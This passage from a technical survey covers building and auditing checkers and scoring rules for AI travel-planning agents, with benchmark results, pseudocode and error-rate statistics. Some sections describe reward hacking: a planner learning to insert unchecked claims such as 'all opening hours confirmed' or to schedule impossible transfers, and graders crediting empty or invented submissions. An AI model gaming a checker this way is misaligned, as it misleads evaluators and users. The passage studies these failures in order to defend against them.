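| After imitation and GRPO | 80.3% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4, for comparison | 75.6% | 70.4% |

Most of the improvement came from imitation, and reinforcement learning added 3 to 6 points. The results come from a single training run, so some of the gain from reinforcement learning could be due to chance.

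Other evidence suggests that the plans did improve. When experts compared feasible plans for simple requests, they preferred GPT-5.4's plans to the untrained Qwen model's 70.1% of the time, but to the GRPO model's only 47.7%. In live use, people accepted 16.1% of the GRPO model's plans, compared with 7.35% from the system it replaced. However, acceptance doesn't show that a plan works, because users accept it before trying to follow it.

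The reward also can't train a model to time activities precisely. Plans place activities in the morning, afternoon or evening, so a lunch that starts 15 minutes too early gets the same reward as one that starts on time. *HiMAP-Travel* has a similar limit, because its planner trained on 45 TravelPlanner requests with a reward for meeting TravelPlanner's constraints, which don't cover times within a day.

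#### Experiments with wrong rewards

Random errors in the reward seem to do limited harm. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed training with a pass-or-fail reward and found that its effect depends on the sign of a − f. If a − f is positive, valid answers earn more on average and become more common, and noise mainly slows learning. If it is zero, the reward favours neither valid nor invalid answers, and if it is negative, training makes the model worse. Experiments on Python tasks with artificial errors showed the same turning point at zero.

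Real checkers make the same mistakes repeatedly, which may be more harmful than making random ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which training tolerated random errors in up to 15% of verdicts. In controlled arithmetic tasks, however, performance sometimes collapsed when the checker systematically accepted wrong answers.

Zhang then tested how a real checker's mistakes affect training. The experiment trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, using five random seeds. One copy's rewards came from the original tests, about three per task, and the other's came from a stricter set of about 105 per task.

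The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points. Of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones, about 48% were actually wrong. In the other cases, the stricter tests were often wrong or the verdict was unclear. Yet on new tasks, the model trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the one trained with the original tests, and the data ruled out a gap of more than about 0.75 points.

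The share of falsely rewarded programs did not grow during training. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, so training seems to have kept them rather than taught the model to find new loopholes. Larger models or longer training could produce different results.

Zhang could also predict where the false rewards would appear by sampling 16 programs per task before training and running both sets of tests on them. This identified the weak tasks well, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A developer could do the same for a travel planner by comparing its usual checker with a stricter one on a sample of plans.

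When a checker is used to choose training examples, wrong answers it accepts can also end up in the training data. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows mathematically that a larger share of the accepted answers is wrong when the model is weaker. It also argues that sampling many answers per problem gives rare wrong answers more chances to enter the training data.

#### Likely effects on planners

The experiments with wrong rewards used code and arithmetic, so their consequences for schedules are plausible but unproven. A checker with no transfer rule gives the same reward to a valid plan and to one whose only fault is an impossible transfer, so training doesn't favour the valid plan. If the reward is also higher for fuller days, the planner could learn to schedule short transfers, because they leave room for another activity. The average value of a − f could still be well above zero, which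 would hide this problem.

Training a planner on false rejects could also bias its choices. For example, if a calendar checker accepts only the earliest free slot, the planner will probably learn to choose early slots even when the user has no preference.

*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) cites work in which language-model judges rewarded certain trigger words regardless of the answer. If a phrase such as "all opening hours confirmed" raised the score, a planner could learn to add it to plans it has not checked.

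## Building a checker and testing it

A checker can avoid many of the errors described so far if it takes from the plan only the planner's choices of where to go, when to start and finish, and how to travel. Opening hours, prices and journey times are facts about the world, so the checker looks them up and ignores the plan's values.

### The procedure

```
test(condition, values):
    if any value is missing: return UNKNOWN
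    if the condition holds: return PASS
    return FAIL

check(plan, request, source):
    acts = read_choices(plan)        # places, dates, times, transport
    if acts omits anything requested: return FAIL
    for each activity a in acts:
        rec = source.match(a.name, a.city, a.date)
        test "slot":      a.start is one of rec.slots
        test "hours":     a.start to a.end lies within rec.hours
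        test "duration":  a.end - a.start >= rec.minimum
    for each activity b that follows an activity a:
        move = source.travel_time(a, b, b.transport)
        test "travel":    b.start >= a.end + move + source.buffer(b)
    test "budget":        sum of source prices <= request.budget
    return the result of every test
```

The plan passes only if every test returns PASS, and it fails if any test returns FAIL. If no test fails but at least one returns UNKNOWN, the plan's result is UNKNOWN.

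Matching needs care, because a wrong match gives correct data about the wrong place, such as another branch of the same restaurant. If the task allows only places in a database, a name with no match there should fail. If the source is a partial map of a real city, an unmatched place may still exist, so the result should be UNKNOWN.

When a rule doesn't apply to a place, the source should record that explicitly, as "no booking needed" does for the restaurant in the museum example. A blank could also mean that nobody collected the information.

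The original plan for the museum example contains all three requested activities, so the checker goes on to test the six constraints. It never uses the "10-minute transfer" written beside the lunch.

| Constraint | Calculation from the source data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Museum ticket | Ticket for 10:00, visit starts at 10:00 | PASS |
| Museum visit | Minimum 120 minutes, visit lasts 120 | PASS |
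| Restaurant hours | 12:15 to 13:30 lies within 12:00 to 15:00 | PASS |
| Museum to restaurant | 12:00 + 25 + 5 = 12:30, lunch starts at 12:15 | FAIL, 15 minutes early |
| Restaurant to train | 13:30 + 30 + 20 = 14:20, train leaves at 15:20 | PASS |
| Train departure | Listed at 15:20, plan has 15:20 | PASS |

### Why a missing value must not count as a pass

Suppose the map has no route from the museum to the restaurant. The transfer is then UNKNOWN, but a program can easily turn it into a pass by accident:

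- It falls back on the plan's own figure, so 12:00 + 10 + 5 = 12:15.
- It treats the blank as zero, which allows lunch from 12:05.
- It skips the rule and reports that no rule failed.
- It stores the blank as NaN ("not a number"). In most programming languages, asking whether 12:15 is earlier than NaN gives the answer "false", so a rule that fails early lunches never triggers.

Small gaps in the data affect many plans. If 10% of journey times are missing at random, 34% of days with four journeys will have at least one journey that nobody can check.

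If the plan itself is missing a value, such as a time for lunch, it is incomplete and should fail.

Unknown results can be common. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) wrote executable rules for the simulated tools that AI agents use in tests. For one set of tools, tau2-bench, they could not test 96 of 180 rules. They kept those 96 in the total, which lets readers see how much of the system is unchecked.

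### Accepting a plan only on known facts

*Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) formalizes this principle. Its planning system keeps grounded facts, which come from observation, in one store and a model's predictions, with their estimated uncertainty, in another. The system treats unobserved facts as unknown, not false.

Qu calls a verifier sound if its approval guarantees that:

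- every precondition of the plan is among the grounded facts or follows from them by reliable inference rules
- carrying out the plan reaches the goal.

The system may use a prediction to discard a candidate plan, but never to approve one. If a prediction is close to even odds or very uncertain, the system looks up the fact instead. In the museum example, a model's guess that the transfer takes about 20 minutes could rule out lunch at 12:15 without a map lookup, but approving lunch at 12:30 would still require the actual transfer time.

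Lookups can be wrong too. If eᵢ is the highest possible chance that lookup i gives a wrong value, and the verifier is sound, then:

P(accepted plan is feasible) ≥ 1 − Σ eᵢ

With six lookups that are each wrong at most 1% of the time, an accepted plan has at least a 94% chance of being feasible. With 20 lookups that are each wrong at most 2% of the time, the guarantee drops to 60%. Wrong predictions don't weaken this guarantee, because the verifier never uses them.

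This approach also rejects or delays some good plans. A good lunch at 13:00 can't pass while the map is unavailable, a wrong prediction can rule out a valid plan, and every extra lookup takes time.

In Qu's experiments, checking saved more work than it added. On 134 simulated household tasks, such as cooling an apple and putting it in the microwave, removing the verifier raised the failure rate from 2% to 9% and the number of replanning rounds from 3 to 6. Checking may help less with schedules, because a restaurant's website may not list its hours, whereas an agent in a simulated kitchen can open a cupboard and look inside.

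### VeriTrip's comparison with a knowledge base

*VeriTrip* has 228 travel requests and a frozen collection of 8,210 web documents and 4,146 images about 15 cities in China and the United States. Agents search this collection to plan a trip. The researchers also built a knowledge base of facts that agents can't see, including 57,773 entries for flights and trains and 1,056 for attractions. A language model extracted most of the facts from the documents, and people compared every entry with the original.

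The checker splits a plan into individual details, such as a train number, a departure time or a hotel name, and compares each one with the knowledge base. Times and numbers must match exactly, but names need only be similar. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 68.6% of the details right on complex requests, the highest of 11 models.

In one failed plan, the agent found a real train that did not run on the requested date. The checker marked every detail of that journey as wrong, which shows why a match has to include the date.

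This method compares the plan's details to check whether the model invented anything, whereas the procedure above discards the plan's figures and recalculates them to check whether the plan is valid. A plan with a wrong ticket price can still be valid, so it makes sense to report the two results separately.

VeriTrip has two gaps that would matter for the museum example. It doesn't check facts about restaurants, and none of its listed constraints checks a journey within a city against a map. It only limits local travel to 35% of the day's total activity time on full travel days. The lunch at 12:15 could therefore pass.

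### GroupTravelBench's nine checks

*GroupTravelBench* has 650 trips for groups of two to six people. A plan is valid only if it passes all nine of these checks:

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Intercity transport | A flight or train with a feasible schedule covers every journey between cities |
| Hotels | Every night has a hotel, with no double bookings |
| Consistent times | Arrivals and departures are in order, and nobody has two activities at once |
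| Overlap | No attraction, meal or hotel entry overlaps another for the same person |
| Opening hours | Every visit falls within opening hours |
| Local transport | A feasible journey connects consecutive activities in a city |
| Order | Events on each day appear in chronological order |
| Costs | Every item has a cost that agrees with the search results |
| Participants | Everyone listed belongs to the group, and small children have suitable activities |

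The list covers more timing than most test sets, but it has no rule for minimum visit lengths, so a ten-minute museum visit could pass. Some of the checks also overlap. If one person has two activities at the same time, the plan fails both the third and fourth checks, so the number of failed checks can exceed the number of errors.

Qwen3.5-Plus did best, producing valid plans on 12% of tasks, while GPT-5.1 did so on 1%. A result as low as 1% could mean that the planner is poor or that the checker rejects valid plans. Running the checker on plans known to be valid helps tell which.

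### Plans with known answers

The first test is whether valid plans pass. TREK's reference plans, for example, all score 1.0 on its checker. Each task needs more than one valid plan, because a checker that accepts only the reference plan would otherwise pass. For the museum example, the test should include lunches at 12:30, 12:45, 13:00 and 13:15. The 12:30 and 13:15 lunches would catch a checker that treats exact boundaries as violations.

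Next come plans with one planted error each. Start from a valid day, with the museum from 10:00 to 12:00, lunch from 12:45 to 14:00 and the train at 15:20, and make one change at a time:

| Change | Only constraint that should fail |
|---|---|
| Museum from 10:15 to 12:15 | Museum ticket |
| Museum from 10:00 to 11:45 | Museum visit |
| Lunch from 12:15 to 13:30 | Museum to restaurant |
| Lunch from 13:30 to 14:45 | Restaurant to train |
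| Train at 15:50, when none runs | Train departure |
| Restaurant closes at 13:30 in the source data | Restaurant hours |

The last change is to the data because a lunch that starts before 12:00 or ends after 15:00 would break not only the opening hours but also conflict with the museum or the train.

The tester should check which constraint failed, since a plan can fail for the wrong reason. The tester can also run the third test twice, with and without "10-minute transfer" in the plan, to confirm that the note doesn't change the result. Deleting the route from the map should change the result for that transfer to UNKNOWN.

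A checker can have a rule for an error and still miss it. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested their own checker by planting defects in simulated tools. All 25 flags it raised on these defects were correct, but it missed most of the defects. In 29 of the 33 misses they scored, the checker had a relevant rule, but none of its test inputs exposed the defect. It also flagged two of five negative controls, which are cases included to test for false alarms.

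Their audit of existing tools shows why documentation is not enough. One tool was documented as checking that a phone line was active before adding data, but the code for this check had been commented out, so the tool added 40 GB to a suspended line and charged $80. A schedule checker could have a transfer rule disabled in the same way, and planting one transfer error in a test schedule would reveal it.

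### Empty and forged plans

An empty plan schedules nothing outside opening hours, has no overlaps and costs nothing. If every rule begins with "for each activity", a plan without activities satisfies them all. The checker therefore needs a separate test that the plan contains what the traveller asked for.

Bellibatlu and colleagues report that the Agentic Benchmark Checklist study found that τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, counted empty responses as successes. τ-bench compares the final state of a database with the correct one, so empty responses probably passed in tasks where the correct action was to change nothing. Travel tasks with no valid plan carry a similar risk. A checker shouldn't give a blank answer the same credit as an explanation of why the trip is impossible.

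Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, tested the grader of their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. In its tasks, an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service and submits them with a summary and a log. The grader awards up to 100 points for six qualities, such as correctness and completeness. The researchers gave it prepared submissions:

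| Submission | Score out of 1 |
|---|---|
| Correct records | 0.987 |
| Invented records with a consistent summary | 0.987 |
| No records, with a tidy summary and log | 0.648 |
| Correct records with a contradictory summary | 0.589 |

The empty submission scored higher than correct records with a bad summary. To judge correctness, the grader compared the number of submitted records with the number stated in the summary. It never compared the records with the right answer. This is the same mistake as checking an itinerary against its own travel times.

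When the researchers compared submissions with the true records instead, the invented set scored zero and the correct set scored 1.

Other graders did well on similar tests. Zhang and colleagues took 400 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call software tools correctly, and made five submissions for each. The grader passed all 400 correct answers and rejected all 1,600 faulty ones, including those with empty arguments. Tests like these cost very little because they need no new model runs.

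A good set of forged schedules would include a blank page, a day with only one of three requested activities, a day full of invented places, and an invalid plan that ends with "all opening hours confirmed".

### Comparing two readers

One way to find an answer reader's mistakes is to have two independent readers, such as a program and a language model, extract the places and times from the same plans, then have a person check every disagreement.

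*VeriTrip* ran a similar test on its source data. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted facts from 1,000 documents, and both models' results matched the knowledge base exactly on at least 96.8% of the numerical fields.

That is high for a single field, but a plan depends on many. If a reader gets each number right 96.8% of the time and its errors are independent, it will misread at least one number in about a third of plans with a dozen numbers.

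Agreement doesn't prove that both readers are right. For example, both may take "half two" to mean 14:30, although the equivalent German phrase means 13:30. So a person should also read some of the plans the readers agree on.

### Reviewing both passes and failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts recorded as failures in five benchmarks for agents that operate websites and desktop programs. Two language models first labelled every attempt. Two groups of people then independently reviewed the 74 attempts on which the models disagreed and 30 of those on which they agreed.

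| Conclusion | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent failed | 122 | 81.3% |
| The grader rejected a correct result | 16 | 10.7% |
| The task was broken | 7 | 4.7% |
| The evidence was unclear | 5 | 3.3% |

In one broken task, an agent had to show the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery. Graders wrongly rejected 5 of the 23 attempts from WebArena but none of the 24 from WorkArena.

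This audit could not find false accepts because it sampled only attempts recorded as failures. The 10.7% is a share of those failures, whereas a false-reject rate is a share of valid results. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many valid results passed.

Other audits have included passes. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) had people review 750 results from one model on tasks involving online tools. The reviewers agreed with the grader on 74% of all results and about 95% of passes, so most disagreements were about failures.

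Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, applied four checks to 84 recorded passes on professional tasks. They checked whether the benchmark's grader gave the same result again, whether the agent had worked out its answer, whether it had reported its success truthfully, and whether five repeated runs gave consistent results. Only 19 passes met all four checks. A correct answer can fail the last check if the agent succeeds only sometimes, so the other 65 were not all false accepts. But some of the passes scored zero when the researchers ran the grader again.

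To measure both error rates, reviewers need to sample passes and failures from the same set of plans. Take the earlier example of 1,000 plans, of which the checker passed 275 and failed 725. Reviewing one plan in five might give this result:

| | Reviewed | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 55 | 19 | 36 |
| Failed | 145 | 1 | 144 |

The checker passed 36 of the 180 invalid plans, a false-accept rate of 20%. It failed 1 of the 20 valid plans, a false-reject rate of 5%. If reviewers had looked only at the 145 plans it failed, they would have found one mistake and concluded that the checker was excellent.

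The sample includes the same fraction of the passes as of the failures, so no weighting is needed. If the reviewers had checked every pass but only one failure in five, each reviewed failure would have to count five times.

### How large an audit must be

Suppose a checker passes 20 of 200 plans that are known to be invalid. The observed false-accept rate is p = 0.10 with n = 200. The Wilson interval, which Dong and colleagues also use, gives a 95% confidence interval with z = 1.96:

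- centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.1096 / 1.0192 = 10.8%
- half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.0427 / 1.0192 = 4.2%

The interval for the false-accept rate runs from 6.6% to 14.9%, and this uncertainty carries over to any score corrected for checker errors. For example, with a false-reject rate of 5%, a reported pass rate of 27.5% could mean a true rate of about 16% to 24%.

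| Invalid plans tested | Interval if 10% pass | Upper limit if none pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.3% to 21.4% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 5.5% to 17.4% | 3.7% |
| 200 | 6.6% to 14.9% | 1.9% |
| 500 | 7.7% to 12.9% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% to 12.0% | 0.4% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many plans. A couple of hundred invalid plans are enough to tell a checker that passes 10% of them from one that passes 30%, but not from one that passes 8%. Even a sample with no errors can be too small to rule out a high error rate. WorkArena's result of no errors in 24 attempts is compatible with a rate of up to 14%.

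Testing a checker requires enough invalid plans, and a strong planner produces few of them. If 90% of its plans are valid, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 100 invalid ones. Planted errors can supply more, but they may be easier to find than real ones, so it is better to report the two groups separately. Two hundred versions of the same ten itineraries also provide much less information than 200 different itineraries.

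The interval doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, two language models and two groups of people judged the same 104 attempts, and the share of verdicts that each model or group called wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Written instructions and a second reviewer may therefore be more useful than a larger sample.

### Frozen data and live data

Freezing the data, as TravelPlanner does, makes scores comparable, but those scores are weak evidence of how well a model would handle live booking. *VeriTrip* uses flight and train data from a few weeks in late 2025 and warns against applying its results to sold-out tickets or changing prices.

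Frozen data can also cause false rejects if they cover too little. In the benchmark by Kamiński and colleagues, agents receive recorded responses from online tools. If an agent tries a valid approach that wasn't recorded, it gets an error and fails. A travel test with journey times only for the reference plan's restaurants would penalise any plan that used a different restaurant.

*GroupTravelBench* has more than 250,000 stored search results and simulates a response when none of them fits. Stored results covered only 37.7% of GPT-5.1's searches and 66.8% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Switching to live data barely changed the models' scores. GPT-5.1's average over four measures fell from 41.3% to 40.8%. Simulated responses may therefore be good enough for comparing models, but they can't show whether a particular museum is open.

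Live data can also break tasks. Five of the seven broken tasks that Dong and colleagues found came from a benchmark that uses the open web, where agents ran into search engines that didn't work and tests designed to block robots.

A real traveller needs live data despite these problems. The checker should store the time of each lookup and treat old values as unknown. Opening hours may stay correct for months, but it should check a free slot again just before booking.

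### Uncertain travel times

A transfer listed as 25 minutes might take 20 on a quiet day and 35 in heavy traffic. One solution is to test the plan with both times. In the museum example, with the five-minute buffer, lunch can start no earlier than 12:25 on a quiet day and 12:40 on a busy one.

| Lunch starts | 20-minute transfer | 35-minute transfer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | Too early | Too early | FAIL |
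| 12:30 | Possible | Too early | UNKNOWN |
| 12:45 | Possible | Possible | PASS |

The right range depends on what happens if the traveller is late, so a journey to catch a train needs a more cautious estimate than a walk to lunch. The risk of being late at least once also grows with each journey in the day. If four journeys each have a 95% chance of being on time and the delays are independent, the chance that all four are on time is 81%.

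A test set is simpler with one fixed travel time for each journey, as in TREK. The planner must then get the same travel times and buffers as the checker, or the checker will reject plans that follow the instructions.

### Reasonable tolerances

Some tolerance is sensible when the source data are imprecise. A price converted from another currency may be off by a percent or two, and a plan shouldn't fail because of rounding.

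A large tolerance changes the constraint. *VeriTrip* gives two tolerances for its budget rule, 10% in the list of constraints and 50% in an example of the code. With a $2,000 budget, the first allows a trip costing $2,200 and the second allows $3,000. Anyone comparing results needs to know which tolerance the program used.

Even a small tolerance on times can hide the error that the checker is supposed to find. With a 15-minute tolerance on transfers, the checker would pass the lunch at 12:15. If the same tolerance applied to four journeys in a day, a traveller who stayed the full time at each stop could end up an hour late. The arrival buffer already allows for small delays, and a further tolerance would partly cancel it out.

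A fixed departure time, such as a train that leaves at 15:20, needs no tolerance. For other constraints, the developer can run the checker again with every tolerance set to zero and count how many verdicts change. If many do, the pass rate depends heavily on the tolerances, and readers need to see the pass rates with and without them.

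## Turning checks into a score

A checker produces a list of passes and failures for each plan, and a formula combines these lists into one score. The same set of plans can score 90% under one formula and 40% under another.

### Four summaries of the same plans

Suppose a planner writes N plans. Plan i has c_i hard constraints and meets m_i of them. F is the set of plans that meet every hard constraint, and q_i is a score from 0 to 1 for qualities such as value for money. Researchers commonly use four summaries:

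- Constraints met across all plans: Σ m_i / Σ c_i
- Average share met per plan: (1/N) × Σ (m_i / c_i)
- Feasibility rate: |F| / N
- Quality among feasible plans: (1/|F|) × Σ q_i, counting only the plans in F

Here are five invented plans. Plan C could be the museum day with lunch at 12:15, which meets five of its six constraints.

| Plan | Hard constraints | Met | Share met | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
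| A | 4 | 2 | 50% | Not counted |
| B | 6 | 6 | 100% | 90% |
| C | 6 | 5 | 83.3% | Not counted |
| D | 10 | 10 | 100% | 60% |
| E | 24 | 22 | 91.7% | Not counted |

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints met across all plans | 45 / 50 | 90% |
| Average share met per plan | (50 + 100 + 83.3 + 100 + 91.7) / 5 | 85% |
| Feasibility rate | 2 / 5 | 40% |
| Quality among feasible plans | (90 + 60) / 2 | 75% |

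The first summary gives long plans more weight. Plan E has almost half of all the constraints, so it largely hides how bad plan A is.

The last summary, quality among feasible plans, can rise when the planner gets worse. If plan D broke one constraint, the feasibility rate would fall to 20%, but quality among feasible plans would rise to 90%. In *WorldTravel*, GPT-5.2's feasible plans from text got 85.34% of the prices and hotels right, slightly more than people's 84.76%. But people produced feasible plans more than twice as often. If infeasible plans count as zero quality, GPT-5.2 scores 28% and people score 66%.

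The constraints to count should come from the request, not from the plan. Suppose a planner deletes lunch from the museum day and sends the traveler straight to the station. A program that counts only the constraints on the remaining activities finds that the plan meets all four. If the program counts the six constraints the request calls for, it finds that the plan meets three.

Qi and colleagues follow this principle in TREK, where the checks that apply to a task never depend on the agent's answer. For opening hours, they divide the number of acceptable visits by the number of scheduled visits or the number of cities where the traveller sleeps, whichever is larger. A plan therefore can't get a perfect score by scheduling almost nothing.

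### Why averages flatter

If a plan has 15 constraints and an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, its chance of being valid is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. For 90% of plans to be valid, the planner would have to meet each constraint 99.3% of the time.

Real violations tend to cluster in the same plans. In the text setting of *WorldTravel*, GPT-5.2's plans broke an average of 21.92% of their hard constraints, and 32.67% of the plans were feasible. If GPT-5.2 had met each constraint independently 78.08% of the time, only about 9% to 14% of its plans would have been feasible.

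Feasible plans break no hard constraints, so the infeasible ones must have broken about a third of theirs on average, and many were far from valid. Violations were concentrated in these plans partly because tasks with ten or more hard constraints went much worse than tasks with six or seven.

The average violation rate and the feasibility rate can also rank planners differently. When working from web pages, Claude Opus 4.5 broke fewer constraints than GPT-5.2 (30.86% against 33.18%) but produced fewer feasible plans (14.00% against 19.33%). When the researchers supplied the missing values for 30 tasks, Doubao 1.8 Pro's average violation rate fell from 37.16% to 33.13%, but the number of tasks it solved also fell, from four to one.

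### How TREK scores a plan

A deterministic program scores TREK's 533 solvable and 267 provably impossible tasks, and each task has a reference answer that earns a perfect score.

The scorer tests nine dimensions. For each one, the table shows the share of applicable tasks on which agents fell short of a perfect score.

| What the answer must do | GPT-5.6 | Range across 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Include everything the request names, and leave no day or night empty | 12.8% | 12.8% to 78.2% |
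| Use only flights, hotels, attractions and cars in the database | 5.1% | 5.1% to 40.0% |
| Meet the traveller's unstated needs | 53.7% | 53.7% to 91.2% |
| Book the right city on a single-city trip | 0.4% | 0.4% to 25.1% |
| Book every city on a multi-city trip | 9.6% | 6.7% to 47.2% |
| Stay within budget | 5.3% | 5.3% to 56.7% |
| Judge correctly whether the trip is possible | 4.4% | 4.4% to 48.0% |
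| Visit attractions during opening hours, for long enough | 5.4% | 5.4% to 64.0% |
| Leave enough travel time between activities | 13.3% | 13.3% to 93.8% |

An answer is perfect only if it scores 1.0 on every dimension that applies and passes four basic tests, which include booking something and inventing nothing. GPT-5.6 met this standard on 46.2% of solvable tasks, and the median agent met it on 6.6%. The researchers could not test any Claude model because the provider blocked access from their location.

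Unstated needs, rather than timing, caused most of GPT-5.6's failures. A user may say that the travellers are elderly or bringing pets without listing what they need. Qi and colleagues defined 13 types of traveller and gave each a list of useful facilities. For elderly travellers, the hotel list includes lifts, grab bars, medical contacts and special breakfasts. The chosen hotel must have at least one of these, and similar rules apply to attractions and rental cars.

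The 53.7% needs careful reading because a trip with several cities and more than one type of traveller has many of these checks, and missing one is enough to fail. The researchers also chose the lists themselves and acknowledge that no survey establishes exactly which facilities each group requires. The rule can also be too lenient. The hotel list for disabled travellers includes both ramps and Braille signs, so a hotel with Braille signs but no step-free entrance would pass for a wheelchair user.

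Timing is a much bigger problem for most of the other agents. DeepSeek-V3.2 was almost as reliable as GPT-5.6 at using only real database entries, but it failed the travel-time test on 85.4% of tasks and was perfect on just 4.9% of solvable ones.

Average scores can hide how rarely an agent produces a perfect plan. Qi and colleagues also group the dimensions into four categories: satisfying the traveller, using real entries, producing a physically possible plan, and refusing impossible requests. DeepSeek-V3.2 ranks fifth of 15 agents by the ordinary average of these categories, but tenth by perfect plans. Amazon's Nova Pro averages 36.0% but produced no perfect plans.

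The researchers prefer the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four scores. One very low score pulls it down sharply, so DeepSeek-V3.2 drops to eighth. Nova Pro still gets 19.6%, so even this mean can't replace the share of perfect plans.

### Scoring impossible requests

In the museum example, a train at 14:30 makes the 75-minute lunch impossible. A good scoring rule would treat possible responses as follows:

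| Response | Credit |
|---|---|
| "A 75-minute lunch would end at 13:45, but you need to leave by 13:40." | Full |
| The same explanation, with an offer of a 70-minute lunch | Full |
| "This trip isn't possible." | None, because it gives no reason |
| A plan with a 60-minute lunch and no comment | None, because it silently drops a constraint |
| A blank page | None |

Empty responses need their own scoring rule, because counting them as passes can badly distort scores. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returned nothing succeeded on 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, beating an agent based on GPT-4o.

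On impossible tasks, TREK gives credit only for a refusal that names the right cause, which the scorer works out from the database. The cause is a missing item, a missing flight route or a budget that is too small, with 89 tasks for each. An agent that refused every request and always blamed the budget would get 33% of the impossible tasks right and none of the solvable ones. Two of the 15 agents did worse than that on the impossible tasks, while GPT-5.6 got 97.0% of them right.

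Scores for solvable and impossible tasks should stay separate. Combining them would raise GPT-5.6's score from 46% to 63%, and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, the median agent, from 7% to 34%.

TREK's high refusal scores may not carry over to other settings. Its prompt gives agents the three possible causes and instructions for looking up a named hotel before declaring that it doesn't exist. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) instead made tasks infeasible by hiding a tool that agents needed. The best of nine models still wrongly carried on with 23.5% of these tasks.

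That study also shows why an "impossible" label needs proof. The graders recorded GPT-5.5 as completing 223 of the supposedly infeasible tasks. Either the graders marked failed attempts as successes, or the agent found another way to do the tasks.

#### Offering an alternative

A refusal is more useful if it tells the traveller what would have to change. *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026) describes a trip planner that searches for the smallest change that makes a trip possible, such as a slightly higher budget, one day fewer or a different month. The planner tries each kind of change separately and reruns the whole system to confirm that the new trip works.

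The smallest change may not be the one the traveller wants. Someone might rather skip the museum than hurry lunch. *AWARE-US* (2026) therefore argues that an agent should choose which constraints to relax according to the user's priorities. A scorer should still check the plan against the original request and count a relaxed plan only as an offer.

### Plan, ask or refuse

Sometimes a request is neither solvable nor impossible, because it leaves out something the planner needs to know. TREK tells agents never to ask the user anything, so it can't test how they handle this. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trip+*, allow three kinds of response:

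| Response | When it is correct | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The request is complete, or the planner can look up what is missing | The user reports rain and wants a revised itinerary |
| Clarification | A missing choice or a conflict blocks planning | The user asks to change "the restaurant" without saying which meal |
| No solution | The constraints are clear and the data prove that no plan fits | Every route on a fixed date costs more than the budget |

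*Trip+* has 153 conversations with a total of 570 user turns, set in 40 Chinese cities. The scorer first checks whether the agent chose the right kind of response. If the choice is wrong, the scorer records an error and does not assess the itinerary, so a planner can't earn credit for a detailed plan when it should have asked a question. Gemma-4-31B chose the right kind of response most often, on 90.35% of turns. Unlike TREK's score, the score for this choice doesn't test the reason behind a refusal.

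Skipping those itineraries changes the denominator for plan quality. Qwen3.5-122B chose the right kind of response on only 33.68% of turns, compared with 83.86% for Gemma-4-26B. Its plans still scored slightly higher for feasibility, at 69.35% against 67.61%, so it would rank above Gemma-4-26B on feasibility alone.

These feasibility scores also measure the average share of checks passed, not the share of plans that are feasible. The *Trip+* scorer calculates the share of checks passed for structure, evidence and execution, then averages the three. The execution checks cover transfers, venue times, intercity buffers and budget arithmetic. If these four count equally, a plan whose only fault is an impossible transfer scores 75% for execution and about 92% overall.

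### Partial credit or all-or-nothing

All-or-nothing scoring matches how people use a plan, because a traveller who misses the train gains little from having arrived at the museum on time. It also prevents a plan from making up for a broken constraint by satisfying easy ones.

Passing a plan only if it passes every check has two drawbacks. Weak planners all score close to zero, as the three lowest agents in TREK do, so the score can't show which of them is improving. False rejects also accumulate across rules. If each of 15 rules wrongly fails 1% of the plans that satisfy it, and the errors are independent, the checker rejects 14% of valid plans.

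Partial credit is useful for diagnosis because it shows which constraints a planner breaks and by how much. TREK gives a plan 0.37 on the budget dimension if it overspends by 25% and 0.14 if it overspends by 50%, but counts neither plan as perfect. Reporting the partial score alongside whether the plan is perfect lets developers see progress without counting an over-budget trip as a success.

#### Partial credit in training

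The other argument for partial credit concerns reinforcement learning. With GRPO, the method used to train TripScore's model, the model learns nothing from a request if every plan for it gets a reward of zero.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared four rewards on TravelPlanner. The researchers first trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to imitate 1,198 successful attempts by a stronger model, then trained them using these rewards. The table shows the share of 1,000 test requests for which the plan passed every TravelPlanner rule.

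| Reward | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Partial credit for each rule, plus credit for whole groups and full success | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Credit for whole groups of rules and full success | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Full success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Partial credit at first, full success only at the end | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

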